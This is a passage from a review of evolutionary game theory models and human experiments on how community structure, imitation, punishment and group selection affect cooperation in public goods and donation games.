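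With three levels, only the highest pool is irrelevant. Suppose m3 of the larger communities form the population, a share k2 of what reaches the middle pool stays there, and w3 is the imitation strength between larger communities. Extending the same argument by one stage gives the condition

w3(m3 − 1)[k1r1 + (1 − k1)k2r2 − 1] + m3[w2(m2 − 1)(k1r1 − 1) − w1(m1 − 1)m2] > 0.

The middle pool now affects the required ratio, because a larger community full of cooperators receives more from its middle pool than one full of defectors. But the additional level changes little in this example. With m3 = 20, k2 = 0.5, r2 = 3 and equal imitation strengths at the two upper levels, the ratio falls only from 40 to about 36, because a takeover of all 8,000 players needs just 19 crossings between larger communities, compared with 380 between small ones.

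### Strong imitation and frequent contact

The strength of imitation between communities, w2, determines how much payoffs matter when members of different communities meet. How often they meet is a separate quantity, q2, which affects the spread of cooperation and defection equally and so cancels out of the fixation formulas. More frequent meetings only speed up the process, as long as they remain rare enough for each community to settle on one strategy between meetings. Strong imitation between communities therefore does not mean close contact between them, so the model does not conflict on this point with Chen and colleagues' finding that cooperation falls as more links run between communities.

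Moawad, Abbara and Bitbol (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation in deme-structured populations on graphs*, studied almost the opposite case, in which payoffs do not affect migration between communities. Their communities are groups of microbes. The microbes play the donation game within their own group and occasionally migrate to another. Cooperation affects how fast a microbe divides inside its group, but a group of cooperators sends out no more migrants than a group of defectors.

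A takeover again has two stages. Let γ be the chance that a lone defector takes over a group of cooperators, divided by the chance that a lone cooperator takes over a group of defectors. If one of D groups consists of cooperators, and each group receives migrants at the same total rate as it sends them out, cooperation spreads to all the groups with probability

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ^D).

Setting w2 to zero in the formula of Wang and colleagues gives the same expression. Because defectors win inside groups, γ is above 1 and the probability is below 1/D, its value without selection. A lone cooperator therefore does worse than chance at every benefit and cost, whether the groups form a ring, a lattice or a fully connected network.

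Migration rates do not appear in this formula either. In simulations with more frequent migration, the results on the ring and the lattice seemed to stay the same. On a star, cooperators did better when more microbes moved from the central group to any outer group than came back from it, but selection still worked against them. Moawad and colleagues contrast this with a ring of single players, where death-birth updating favours cooperation once the benefit is a little more than twice the cost. A player's payoff on that ring affects whether its strategy spreads to the next position, whereas in their model it affects only what happens within the player's own group.

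Together, the two models suggest that contact between communities helps cooperation only if it favours the strategies of successful communities. Even then, contact must stay rare. If it were frequent, a cooperator might meet a lone defector from another cooperating community before defection had either taken over that community or died out. In the example with 20 players per community, this defector earns 1.14 from its local pool, compared with a net 0.4 for the cooperator. At w2 = 5, the cooperator would copy the defector 98% of the time, so strong imitation between communities would spread defection.

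Wang and colleagues interpret a large w2 as a positive attitude towards members of other communities. This is misleading, because at w2 = 0 players copy half of the outsiders they consider, whatever those outsiders earn. Raising w2 makes them copy successful outsiders more often and unsuccessful ones less often. The parameter therefore controls how strongly outsiders' earnings affect whether players copy them, which has little to do with whether players like them.

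### Adding punishers

Wang and colleagues also added punishers, who contribute like cooperators but give up some of their own payoff to reduce the payoffs of defectors. Within a community, each punisher reduces each defector's payoff by 1 and its own by 0.5. A community of only punishers also acts as an institution that punishes other communities containing defectors. For each community it punishes, each of its members loses 0.5 and each member of the punished community loses 1.

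Punishers act only against defectors. When there are none, punishers contribute the same amount as cooperators and earn the same payoff, so chance alone decides which strategy spreads. In a population of 400 players, a lone cooperator among punishers takes over with probability 1/400, as does a lone punisher among cooperators.

In this model, mutations are so rare that the population settles on one strategy before the next mutant appears. In the long run, the population moves between full cooperation, full defection and full punishment, and the fixation probabilities determine the share of time it spends in each. The table gives these shares for w1 = 0.1, calculated from the formulas of Wang and colleagues.

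| w2 | Cooperators | Defectors | Punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2% | 31% | 67% |
| 1 | 2% | 51% | 47% |
| 2 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| 4 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 50% | Below 0.1% | 50% |

When w2 is near zero, punishers are the most common strategy, although cooperators almost disappear. The population cycles from punishers to cooperators to defectors and back to punishers. On average, it takes 400 cooperating mutants before one takes over a population of punishers. Cooperators have no defence against defectors, so it then takes only about 13 defecting mutants before one takes over. It takes about 187 punishing mutants before one replaces the defectors. The time the population spends in each state is roughly proportional to these numbers. Without punishers, the population would consist of defectors practically all the time, since a lone cooperator's chance of taking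 over is less than one in a hundred trillion.

A punisher can take over a community of defectors because imitation inside communities depends only weakly on payoff. A single punisher among 19 defectors earns 9.3 less than each of them, but a defector who considers copying it still does so 28% of the time. Once a community of 20 has eight punishers, they earn more than the defectors. Punishers keep nearly every community they take over, and when w2 is near zero, the costs of punishing other communities do not stop the strategy from spreading.

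At w2 = 2, each member of a lone punishing community loses 9.5 by punishing the other 19 communities, whose members lose only 1 each. Punishers therefore look very unsuccessful to outsiders, who almost never copy them. Punishers would have to hold seven of the 20 communities to earn more than defectors elsewhere. A lone punisher's chance of taking over the population falls to about one in two billion. Cooperators cannot replace defectors either, because w2 is still below 40w1.

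Above w2 = 4, cooperators can replace defectors directly. The population then drifts between cooperation and punishment by chance, so the two are equally common. Punishers hardly contribute to the switch from defection, since it happens at the same threshold without them.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied both imitation strengths. Cooperators and punishers were common if w1 was weak or w2 was strong, and defectors dominated if both were strong. Their statement that punishers are always more abundant than defectors when communities are sufficiently large and numerous holds only when those are the only two strategies. In that case, even at w2 = 2, a lone punisher is far more likely to replace defectors than a lone defector is to replace punishers. When cooperators are also present, defectors do not have to replace punishers directly, because cooperators first replace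 punishers by chance and defectors then replace the cooperators.

### Slow contact and rare mutation

The two-stage argument is exact only if meetings between communities are extremely rare. When payoffs hardly matter, a successful takeover of a 20-player community takes about 700 meetings inside it, so outsiders will not interfere only if they are involved in far fewer than one meeting in a thousand. Many real communities are surely less isolated, and their members would often meet outsiders before either strategy had taken over. Wang and colleagues do not test how accurate their formulas are in such communities.

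Mutation must also be rare. *How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) shows that in most games with N players, the approximation is good if the mutation rate is below 1/(N ln N), or about 0.0004 for 400 players. The exception is games in which each strategy does best against the other, so that both tend to persist. There the mutation rate must be below e^−N/√N, or about 10^−175 for 400 players. The multilevel game is not one of these, but its population is divided, and it can take a very long time for contacts between communities to spread a strategy. The mutation rate would therefore probably have to be well below the usual bound.

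Many theoretical studies make the same assumption. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) lists many that deal with direct reciprocity, where players respond to how a partner has treated them. Some researchers did vary the mutation rate and found no benefit from raising it, but many of their simulations used conditions that favour cooperation even when mutations are rare.

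In the multilevel game, more frequent mutation would probably change the results for punishers most. Punishers are neutral relative to cooperators only when the population has no defectors. If mutation kept producing defectors, punishers would lose payoff by punishing them and cooperators would not, so cooperators would replace punishers faster than by chance. But punishers would also have more opportunities to attack defectors together, which the calculation rules out by allowing only one mutant at a time.

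A population can also take a very long time to reach its long-run shares. At w1 = 0.1 and w2 = 2, about 80 million cooperating mutants would have to appear before one took over a population of defectors, compared with about 20 defecting mutants for a population of cooperators. Over any realistic period, the starting state could matter more than the long-run average.

Another important simplification is that punishers do not punish cooperators, who benefit from punishment without paying for it and are therefore second-order free-riders. If punishers also fined cooperators, a lone cooperator would earn less than the punishers around it, and the drift that lets defectors return would slow or stop. Wang and colleagues note that such second-order punishment can change the outcome drastically, as earlier work on single-level games had shown. The model also omits antisocial punishment, in which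 defectors punish cooperators, and this too can change the outcome drastically.

### Later models with local and global goods

Cooperators in the model of Wang and colleagues always split their contribution in the same way, but later researchers mostly let players choose which good to support. In *The evolution of universal cooperation*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2023) let each player contribute to a good for its own group, contribute to a good for everyone, or keep the money. Their main calculation used two groups of four. A contribution cost 1 and produced a total of 2 for the player's own group or 3 for the whole population.

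After the contribution stage, players met in pairs, and each could give up 1 unit of payoff to give the partner a benefit h. Universal cooperators contributed to the global good and helped other universal cooperators. Parochial cooperators contributed to their group's good and helped only parochial cooperators in their own group. Free-riders neither contributed nor helped. A player's partner came from its own group with probability p, so players met only group members when p = 1 and met insiders and outsiders equally often when p = 0.5.

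| Benefit of help (h) | Closed groups (p = 1) | Open groups (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Parochial cooperation | Free-riding |
| 7 | Parochial cooperation | Universal cooperation |

Here, too, everyone shares the global good equally, so it cancels out of the copying rule. Universal cooperators can win only by receiving more help. In open groups, they help one another across group boundaries, whereas parochialists can expect help only inside their own group. In closed groups this advantage disappears, and groups with many parochialists also earn more from their local good.

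Universal cooperation in this model therefore requires contact across groups, but the contact differs from that in the model of Wang and colleagues. Players in the later model can copy anyone in the population, and p determines only whom they help. Opening the groups also allowed free-riders to take over when help was worth little. In an accompanying experiment with people, contact between groups also made universal cooperation more common.

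In further simulations with eight groups, universal cooperation increased as the groups grew from 4 to 64 members. When Gross and colleagues instead divided 128 players into more groups, universal cooperation became less common, but the groups also became smaller, so these simulations alone do not separate the effects of group number and group size.

Large groups help universal cooperation in the later model but harm cooperation in the earlier model of Wang and colleagues. These results need not conflict, because the models measure different kinds of success. In the earlier model, cooperation must survive against defectors inside every community, whereas in the later one, universal cooperation also competes with parochial cooperation. Large groups may help universal cooperation because their mix of strategies is usually close to that of the whole population, while a small group can easily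 start with a majority of parochialists by chance.

Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Their players also contributed to a local pool, a global pool or neither, and then used reputation to decide whom to help, but they could help only members of their own local group. Reputation was enough to keep defectors out when there was only one public good, but with two, local cooperation tended to displace global cooperation, even when global cooperation would have made everyone richer.

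For global cooperation to win against a whole group of local cooperators, its benefit had to exceed the local benefit multiplied by the number of groups. With five groups and a local benefit of 2 per contribution, the global benefit must be above 10, because a group gets back only a fifth of what its members produce for the global pool but everything they produce for the local one. Even this condition may be too generous to global cooperation, since it seems to compare what a group earns after switching with what it earned before. If players instead compared themselves with members of other groups at the same moment, as they do in the model of Wang and colleagues, the global benefit would cancel out and could not protect global cooperation.

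In the letter *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024) objected that the pessimistic result depends on confining help to local groups. When people can also help outsiders, a good reputation among outsiders becomes valuable, and global cooperation can spread. In *Reply to Gross et al*, Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024) agreed that global cooperation would be more stable if people dealt with many outsiders more often than with members of their own group. But they defended their assumption by arguing that a local group is, by definition, the people one meets most. The two sides largely agree about how the models behave but disagree about how much contact real groups have with each other.

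Other models add a threshold to the global good. In Du (2018), players either played games with partners who resembled them or contributed to a collective target for a global good. Insurance against the risk of missing the target greatly increased global cooperation. *Evolution of Global Cooperation in Multi-Level Threshold Public Goods Games* (2018) combines such a threshold with income redistribution. A threshold could matter a great deal because a single contribution can then determine whether everyone receives the good, whereas in the model of Wang and colleagues each contribution adds the same amount.

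*Hierarchical Prisoner's Dilemma in Hierarchical Public-Goods Game* (2016) instead makes groups compete for resources while their members play a public goods game inside each group, which creates a dilemma between the individual and group levels. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out competition between whole groups. In their model, communities influence one another only when a player copies an outsider.

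## The size and number of communities

In the nested model of Wang and colleagues, increasing the number of players per community from 5 to 40 raised the required ratio of imitation strengths about tenfold. Critical benefit-to-cost ratios likewise grow with the size of cliques. In most other models, too, many small communities do better than a few large ones. The size of this advantage depends on whether strategies spread between communities one player at a time or whole groups replace one another. In many models, however, members of larger communities also have more partners, and this alone can account for the effect.

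### Communities that rarely meet

Pires and Broom (2024), in *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities*, modelled m communities of n players, where each community has a home place on a network. At every step, each player independently stays at home or visits an adjacent place, then plays a group game with whoever is there. A player whose home has d adjacent places stays with probability h/(h + d) and visits each adjacent place with probability 1/(h + d). With h = 30 and three adjacent places, players spend 91% of their time at home. Pires and Broom study the limit of very large h, where almost all games and changes of strategy happen inside communities.

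As in the nested model, a strategy then takes over one community, or disappears from it, before the next contact with outsiders. Let f_C be the fitness of a player in a fully cooperating community and f_D that of a player in a fully defecting one. Let u_C be the chance that a lone cooperator takes over a community of defectors, and u_D the chance that a lone defector takes over a community of cooperators. Under four of the six update rules that Pires and Broom compare, cooperation beats defection if

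f_C / f_D > (u_D / u_C)^(m/(m − 1)).

The left side is the advantage of cooperating communities over defecting ones. The ratio u_D/u_C on the right is the advantage of defectors inside a community, which builds up over more steps when the community is larger. The number of communities enters only through the exponent, which is 2 for two communities, 1.09 for twelve and close to 1 for a hundred.

The six rules differ in whether a birth, a death or a link is chosen first, and in whether payoffs affect births or deaths. The important difference is which choice payoffs influence. Under the four rules above, they influence a choice made across the whole population, or global competition. Under the other two, which include death-birth updating, the first player is chosen at random and payoffs influence only the choice among its neighbours, or local competition. Local competition makes the advantage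 of cooperating communities count twice, because a cooperator competing for a vacancy in a defecting community has rivals with low payoffs, while a defector competing for a vacancy in a cooperating community has rivals with high payoffs. Local competition also weakens selection inside communities.

Pires and Broom applied these rules to ten social dilemmas. The table gives the conditions for five of them when selection is weak and there are many communities. B/c is the ratio of the reward to the cost of cooperating, which in the ordinary public goods game is the enhancement factor r.

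| Game | n = 10, global | n = 10, local | n = 50, global | n = 50, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good shared only by the other members | Never | Above 9 | Never | Above 49 |
| Ordinary public goods game | Above 10 | Above 5 | Above 50 | Above 25 |
| Snowdrift game (cooperators split the cost) | Above 2.9 | Above 1.4 | Above 4.5 | Above 2.2 |
| Fixed reward that needs a minimum number of cooperators | Above 100 | Above 50 | Above 2,500 | Above 1,250 |
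| Hawk–dove game | Below 2.5 | Below 2.9 | Below 10.2 | Below 10.4 |

Larger communities make cooperation harder in every game except the last, but by very different amounts. In the ordinary public goods game, the threshold is n under global competition and n/2 under local competition. In the snowdrift game, it grows only logarithmically, because each cooperator's cost falls as others join. If the reward is three times the cost, cooperation can evolve in this game in communities of up to 10 players under global competition and up to 231 under local competition. With a fixed reward, the threshold rises with the square of the community's size, because each member's share shrinks as the community grows.

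In the hawk–dove game, players share a resource that already exists. Cooperators divide it evenly, while defectors fight over it and are harmed when they lose. Defectors in a large community fight often, which favours cooperators, so cooperation can survive higher rewards. Under local competition, the effect of community size is less regular. Communities of two always favour cooperation, communities of four are the least favourable, and larger ones are more favourable than communities of four.

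The result for the ordinary public goods game under global competition is weaker than it looks. When r exceeds n, contributors get back more from their own contribution than they put in, so a player who calculated its own interest would contribute anyway. Dividing the population still has some effect, because in a single mixed group each defector earns more than each cooperator at any r, and players who copy success switch to defection. Communities sustain contributions that leave the contributor worse off only under local competition, for r between n/2 and n.

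### Why the connections drop out

How the communities are connected does not affect these conditions. A ring of communities, a star and a fully connected network all give a lone cooperator the same chance of taking over. This seems to be because any two adjacent communities exchange visits at nearly equal rates when players rarely leave home, so strategies spread along each link equally often in both directions. Which pair of communities meets next therefore affects how soon the number of cooperating communities changes, but not whether it is more likely to rise or fall.

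The finding therefore applies to the outcome, not the time taken to reach it, and may not hold when migration between groups is unequal. Moawad and colleagues found that the pattern of connections mattered on a star network where more migrants left the central group than returned. Pires and Broom also expect the connections to matter once visits become common, because the groups that play together then include members of several communities.

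### Size and number separately

For a public good shared only by the other members, Pires and Broom also give the exact weak-selection condition for any number of communities under local competition. With N = nm players in all, it is

B/c > (n − 1)(N − 2) / (N − 2(n − 1)).

Twelve communities of ten players, for example, require a ratio above 9 × 118/102, or 10.4. With only two such communities the threshold is 81, with four it is 15.5, and with a hundred it is 9.1. Going from two communities to four cuts the threshold by about four fifths, but adding more beyond a dozen or so lowers it very little. Community size still matters however many communities there are, because the threshold never falls below n − 1 for communities of n players.

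The ordinary public goods game under global competition follows a similar pattern. Substituting its payoffs into Pires and Broom's general formula gives

r > 1 + (n − 1)m/(m − 1).

This is also the condition in the nested model of Wang and colleagues if all contributions stay in the local pool and imitation is equally strong within and between communities. The models differ in many details, but in both, cooperation that starts with a single cooperator has to take over every community from within, where defectors have the advantage.

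### Groups that grow, split and replace one another

Cooperation would spread more easily if a cooperating group could produce another cooperating group directly. Traulsen and Nowak (2006) modelled this in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*. Players meet only members of their own group in a donation game, and those with higher payoffs reproduce faster, so groups of cooperators grow faster. When a group exceeds its maximum size of n, it usually loses a random member. Occasionally it instead splits in two, and a random group disappears to keep the number of groups at m. Selection favours cooperation if

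B/c > 1 + n/m.

The condition assumes weak selection, many groups, no migration, and splits so rare that each group contains only one strategy by the time it divides.

A short calculation shows where the condition comes from. The first cooperator must take over its own group. Compared with the defectors there, it pays the cost and is the one player who cannot receive its own help, which reduces its chance in proportion to (n − 1)c + B. Its group must then replace the other groups. Each member of a cooperating group gains B − c, which raises the chance in proportion to (m − 1)(B − c). Cooperation is favoured if the gain exceeds the loss, which requires

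B/c > 1 + n/(m − 2).

The fuller formula gives nearly the same result as the simpler one when there are many groups. For twelve groups of ten, the simpler formula gives 1.83 and the fuller one gives 2. For four groups of thirty, they give 8.5 and 16, so the simpler formula is misleading when there are few groups. With two groups, selection never favours cooperation.

The next table divides the same 120 players in four ways and gives the ratio that cooperation needs in each model.

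| Communities | Donation game, local competition | Public goods game, global competition | Groups that split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 60 | 3,481 | 119 | Never favoured |
| 4 of 30 | 55 | 40 | 16 |
| 12 of 10 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| 24 of 5 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 1.2 |

Cooperation does better with many small communities in every column, but it needs far lower ratios when groups split. In the other two models, cooperators must overcome the defectors' advantage again in each community they enter. When groups split, cooperators must do this only once, in the group where the first cooperator appears, because a group of cooperators splits into groups made up entirely of cooperators. As the number of groups grows very large, the threshold ratio approaches 1 for any group size.

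When cooperators cluster on a lattice or in a community, they help one another, but their strategy still spreads from player to player. *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (2016) gives the biologist John Maynard Smith's criterion for group selection in the strict sense: groups must be able to reproduce, by splitting or by sending out founders, and must also die out. Most models with communities do not meet this criterion, so Traulsen and Nowak's low thresholds should not be applied to them.

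### When groups compete with their neighbours

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, a new group can replace any other, wherever it is. Akdeniz and van Veelen's *The cancellation effect at the group level* notes that earlier models of group selection also assumed that all groups compete equally with all others. If groups mostly replace their neighbours, successful cooperating groups may often replace other cooperating groups, so their advantage does less to spread cooperation.

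*Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, 2026) studies 1,000 groups of about 100 individuals arranged on a ring. Individuals can cooperate to any degree between 0 and 1. A full cooperator loses 1 and gives its partner 2.5, and one that cooperates at half that level loses and gives half as much. Individuals play everyone in their own group, and those with higher payoffs reproduce faster.

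The groups also play a prisoner's dilemma against their two neighbours, each using its members' average level of cooperation as its strategy. A cooperative group raises its neighbours' payoffs and lowers its own. Cooperative groups grow faster in Traulsen and Nowak's model, but here the average birth rate is the same in every group. Cooperation is therefore at a disadvantage both within and between groups, which makes this model a much harder test for it.

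In one version, a group chosen from the whole ring splits, and one half replaces a neighbour. When this neighbour was chosen at random, cooperation disappeared, even without selection inside groups. When the half replaced the neighbour with the lower payoff, cooperation could persist. In the other version, one group dies out and a neighbour splits to fill its place. Cooperation could persist there too, if the neighbour with the higher payoff was the one that split.

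Selection in the global step was optional. When groups died out first, cooperation was highest if the dying group was chosen completely at random. When groups split first, favouring successful groups helped cooperation only if selection within groups was fairly strong and the two halves differed little. This agrees well with Pires and Broom, who found that cooperation could evolve in their strictest game only under local competition.

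When a group splits, its members are divided between the two halves at random. Making this division more uneven also raised cooperation, because the halves then differed more, which strengthened selection between groups. This suggests that small groups have an advantage. If half the members of a group cooperate and each member joins one half by a coin toss, the share of cooperators in a half typically deviates from 50% by about 5 percentage points in a group of 100, but by about 16 in a group of 10. However, Ispolatov and colleagues did not vary the size or number of groups, so they did not test this.

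The results were similar on a square lattice of 50 by 50 groups with a benefit of 4.5. Cooperation averaged 0.59, and doubling the strength of selection inside groups lowered it only to 0.51.

### Larger communities or more partners?

In a closed community of n players, everyone has n − 1 partners, so enlarging the community also adds partners. Replacing n − 1 with k turns Pires and Broom's condition for a good shared by the other members into Allen and colleagues' formula for a network where everyone has k links. That formula depends only on k and the total population, so the size and number of communities have no separate effect here. For example, three communities of 40 in which each member has only nine links need the same benefit-to-cost ratio, 10.4, as twelve closed communities of ten.

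The same is true of the public goods game if players compare themselves with one neighbour at a time. Wang and Su, in *Public goods games on any population structure*, extended the method of meeting times to games in which every player hosts a group made up of itself and its neighbours, so that a contribution also reaches players two steps away. If everyone has the same number of links and the groups have G members, cooperation needs

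r > (N − 1)G / (N − G).

For 120 players in groups of ten, the threshold is 10.8, as in the table above for twelve closed communities. The formula does not depend on whether the groups are separate or overlap across the network.

Under death-birth updating, by contrast, closed groups have a real advantage in the public goods game. For a large population, Wang and Su obtain

r > G² / [(G − 2)C + G + 2],

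where C is the clustering coefficient. With groups of ten, the threshold is 8.3 on a network without triangles and 5 when everyone in a group is linked to everyone else. The lower figure is the n/2 that Pires and Broom found. Community structure therefore helps here even when the number of partners stays the same, but what helps is the density of the links inside a group and not its size.

*Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* suggests why the games differ in this way. Its approximate threshold for the donation game depends on the probability that a random walk returns to its starting point after two steps. If all links are equally strong, this probability averages 1 divided by the average number of links per node, however the links are arranged, and the threshold is the same as in Fotouhi and colleagues' approximation for random communities.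 The public goods formula also includes the probability of a return after three steps, which requires a triangle of links.

The same study compares the threshold value of r for the public goods game with the average group size. When r is above that size, the average player gets back more than they contribute. Of about 30,000 random networks with equally strong links, only 42% had a positive threshold below the average group size. The share rose to 76% when links between hubs were weaker. So many networks support public goods only at values of r where the average player would no longer face a dilemma.

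Similar caution applies to Wang and Su's finding that public goods games can support cooperation on nearly every network. They calculated thresholds for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players and found that contributions could be favoured on all but the complete networks, where everyone is linked to everyone else. In the donation game under death-birth updating, cooperation was never favoured on about half of the networks. But a contributor to a public good gets part of its own contribution back, unlike a donor in the donation game. On four real networks, including 16 tribes in New Guinea and 29 schoolchildren in Australia, the threshold for r was between about 1.4 and 2.3 times the average number of links.

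Simulations with strong selection also rarely separate the effect of community size from that of the number of partners. In one exception, Cooper and colleagues capped community size without changing the number of links each newcomer made, and cooperation rose only slightly. However, their communities had hubs, which might be less influential in larger communities.

### When larger communities do no harm

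A community built around a hub can grow without giving most of its members more partners. On a large star, Wang and Su's threshold is 4, however many leaves there are. Each leaf takes part in two public goods games, its own with two players and the hub's with everyone. It contributes 2 in all, and almost everything it gets back from its contributions comes from its own game, which returns r/2. The leaf therefore breaks even at r = 4. As in the closed communities under global competition, a single star supports contributions only when contributors get back at least what they put in.

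Joining several stars brings the threshold below this point, and here the number of communities matters separately from their size. If s large stars have hubs that are all linked to one another, the threshold under death-birth updating is

(12s − 4) / (9s − 7).

The required r is 1.82 for two stars, 1.40 for ten and 1.33 for a very large number. When players compare themselves with one neighbour at a time, it falls from 4 to 2.67 when two stars are joined and approaches 2 as more are added. But under birth-death updating, where successful players reproduce and replace a random neighbour, the required r is still 4 for two joined stars. More communities therefore help only under some update rules, and most of the benefit comes from joining the first two.

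Repeated games can reverse the advantage of small groups. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* studies players who respond to how a partner has treated them. As in the other models, cooperation rose with the number of groups and then levelled off, but it also tended to rise with group size. One likely reason is that in a group of two, a player's only partner is also its only rival within the group, so defecting gives it an advantage over that rival. In larger groups, two players who cooperate with each other can both do better than the rest.

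With the total population fixed at 120, dividing it into more, smaller groups helped cooperation at a benefit of 1.5, hindered it at 3 and made no difference at 6. In this model, increasing the number of groups and reducing their size can have opposite effects on cooperation.

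## Experiments with people

Apart from one experiment by Gross and colleagues, all the results so far come from calculations and simulations in which players change strategy by a fixed rule, but real people may follow other rules. Experiments with volunteers show how much the shape of a network affects them, how they choose between local and wider public goods, and how differences in rank affect cooperation.

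### Cliques, rings and random networks

Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, came closest to testing the effect of links between communities. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and put 24 of them on each network, each with five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Each contributed point returned 0.4 points to the contributor and gave 0.4 to each neighbour, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the neighbours together gained 2.

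Suri and Watts began with four separate cliques of six people. They then joined the cliques by swapping the ends of links, which kept everyone's number of neighbours the same. The table's counts of links between cliques follow from these swaps and the reported clustering coefficients. The critical ratios come from Allen and colleagues' formula for networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

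| Network | Links between the original cliques (of 60) | Clustering coefficient | Games played | Critical benefit-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate cliques | 0 | 1.00 | 4 | Never favoured |
| Two pairs of joined cliques | 4 | 0.80 | 3 | 25 |
| Ring of four cliques | 8 | 0.60 | 8 | 7.9 |
| The same ring after four random swaps | At most 16 | 0.41 | 4 | 7.9 |
| Random network | About 47 | 0.09 | 4 | 7.9 |

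Contributions declined in much the same way on all five networks. They did not differ significantly between networks in any round, and the smallest p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce differences at least this large) was 0.17. But with only three to eight games per network, a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

Suri and Watts contrast this result with earlier theoretical work, which had led them to expect more cooperation in tight groups. But the weak-selection theory for death-birth updating does not predict that tight groups would help here. Each neighbour gained 0.4 at a net cost of 0.12 per neighbour, a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 3.3. This is below the critical ratio, which is the same for all the connected networks in the experiment. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that tight groups reinforce cooperation, but not against the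 weak-selection theory.

In 30 further games, a computer played four positions and always contributed either everything or nothing. People gave more when a computer-controlled neighbour contributed everything and less when it contributed nothing. The effect was about as large in cliques as on random networks. Triangles did make linked players' contributions more alike, but this lowered contributions near defectors as well as raising them near cooperators.

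Generosity did not spread any further. When Suri and Watts placed the generous computer players in adjacent pairs, people two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given without them. People with two of these players as neighbours also gave less than people with one, perhaps because they could free-ride on so much generosity.

Neither this experiment nor any described below varied only the links between communities. Suri and Watts kept the number of neighbours fixed, but their swaps also broke triangles and changed the distances between players. A cleaner test would start with communities that have few triangles.

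### A large network with hubs

The largest experiment compared a lattice with a network that had hubs. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. The 625 students on the lattice had four neighbours each, while the 604 on the other network had between 2 and 16. Mutual cooperation paid 7, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and any player facing a defector got nothing, so the temptation b was 10/7, or 1.43. Players had to make the same choice towards all their neighbours.

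Over 51 rounds, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to about 40%, then slowly to about 30%. The two networks gave nearly identical results, and students with many links did not cooperate noticeably more or less than the rest. In another 59 rounds, the students received new neighbours every round, and cooperation was low from the start. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* reported an earlier experiment with the same payoffs on a smaller lattice, in which cooperation also declined to a low level without disappearing.

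At this temptation, cooperators dominated Santos and Pacheco's scale-free networks. But the experiment was not a close test of their mechanism. The students saw their neighbours' payoffs per link, which removes most of a hub's advantage even in simulations. The largest hubs had only 16 links. The experiment was also short, given that hubs in simulations can take thousands of rounds to switch to cooperation.

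### When a fixed network helps

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, give another reason why earlier experiments found no benefit from networks. Six of those experiments, including Suri and Watts's, did not meet the theoretical condition for large networks, which requires the benefit-to-cost ratio, B/c, to exceed the number of neighbours, k.

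To test the condition, Rand and colleagues arranged people on rings. Each person was linked to the nearest one, two or three people on either side. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points. After every round, people saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned.

In the laboratory, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6. Cooperation stayed high on fixed rings but declined when players changed positions every round. The difference over the second half of the game was significant (p = 0.039).

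Rand and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,163 people, covering all nine combinations of 2, 4 or 6 neighbours with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, 4 or 6. Participants played 15 rounds in rings of about 24 people. In the second half of the game, cooperation held steady when the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours and kept falling otherwise. The difference in the last round was significant (p = 0.002) and remained so after controlling for the ratio itself (p = 0.047), so a high benefit alone did not explain the result.

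Cooperators formed clusters only when the condition held. Those surrounded entirely by cooperators switched to defection 5.1% of the time when it held and 14.1% of the time when it failed. Such switches break up clusters. Rand and colleagues calculate that, at a switching rate of 5.1%, the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment is an awkward exception. For a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 1, 0, b and 0, the condition becomes

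(b + 1)/(b − 1) > k.

At b = 10/7 the left side of the condition is 5.67, which is more than the number of neighbours on either network (four on the lattice and an average of 3.13 on the other). Cooperation should have held on both, but it fell. Rand and colleagues point out that each network was run only once and that teenagers may experiment more than older players. The first objection is fair, though the lattice had many more people than any of the rings. So far, experiments support the condition only on rings.

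Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when participants could change their network links frequently, but not when they rarely could. Participants tended to cut links with defectors and form links with cooperators.

### Local and wider public goods

Experiments on nested groups resemble the multilevel model of Wang and colleagues, except that participants usually decide which good to support. An early example, Blackwell and McKee's *Only for my own neighborhood?* (2003), had a local and a global good. Later researchers cite it as evidence that people give more to the global good when it pays better. *Is There a Bias Toward Contributing to Local Public Goods?* (2010) reports that participants from all three cultures studied gave significantly more to a small group's good than to one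 for everyone.

Nancy Buchan and colleagues ran a similar game with adults in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. Each participant divided 10 tokens between envelopes marked "Personal", "Local" and "World", according to *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation*. Each token was worth the local equivalent of 50 US cents. *Globalization and human cooperation* (2009) reports that people gave more at the global level relative to the local level if they or their countries were more globalised.

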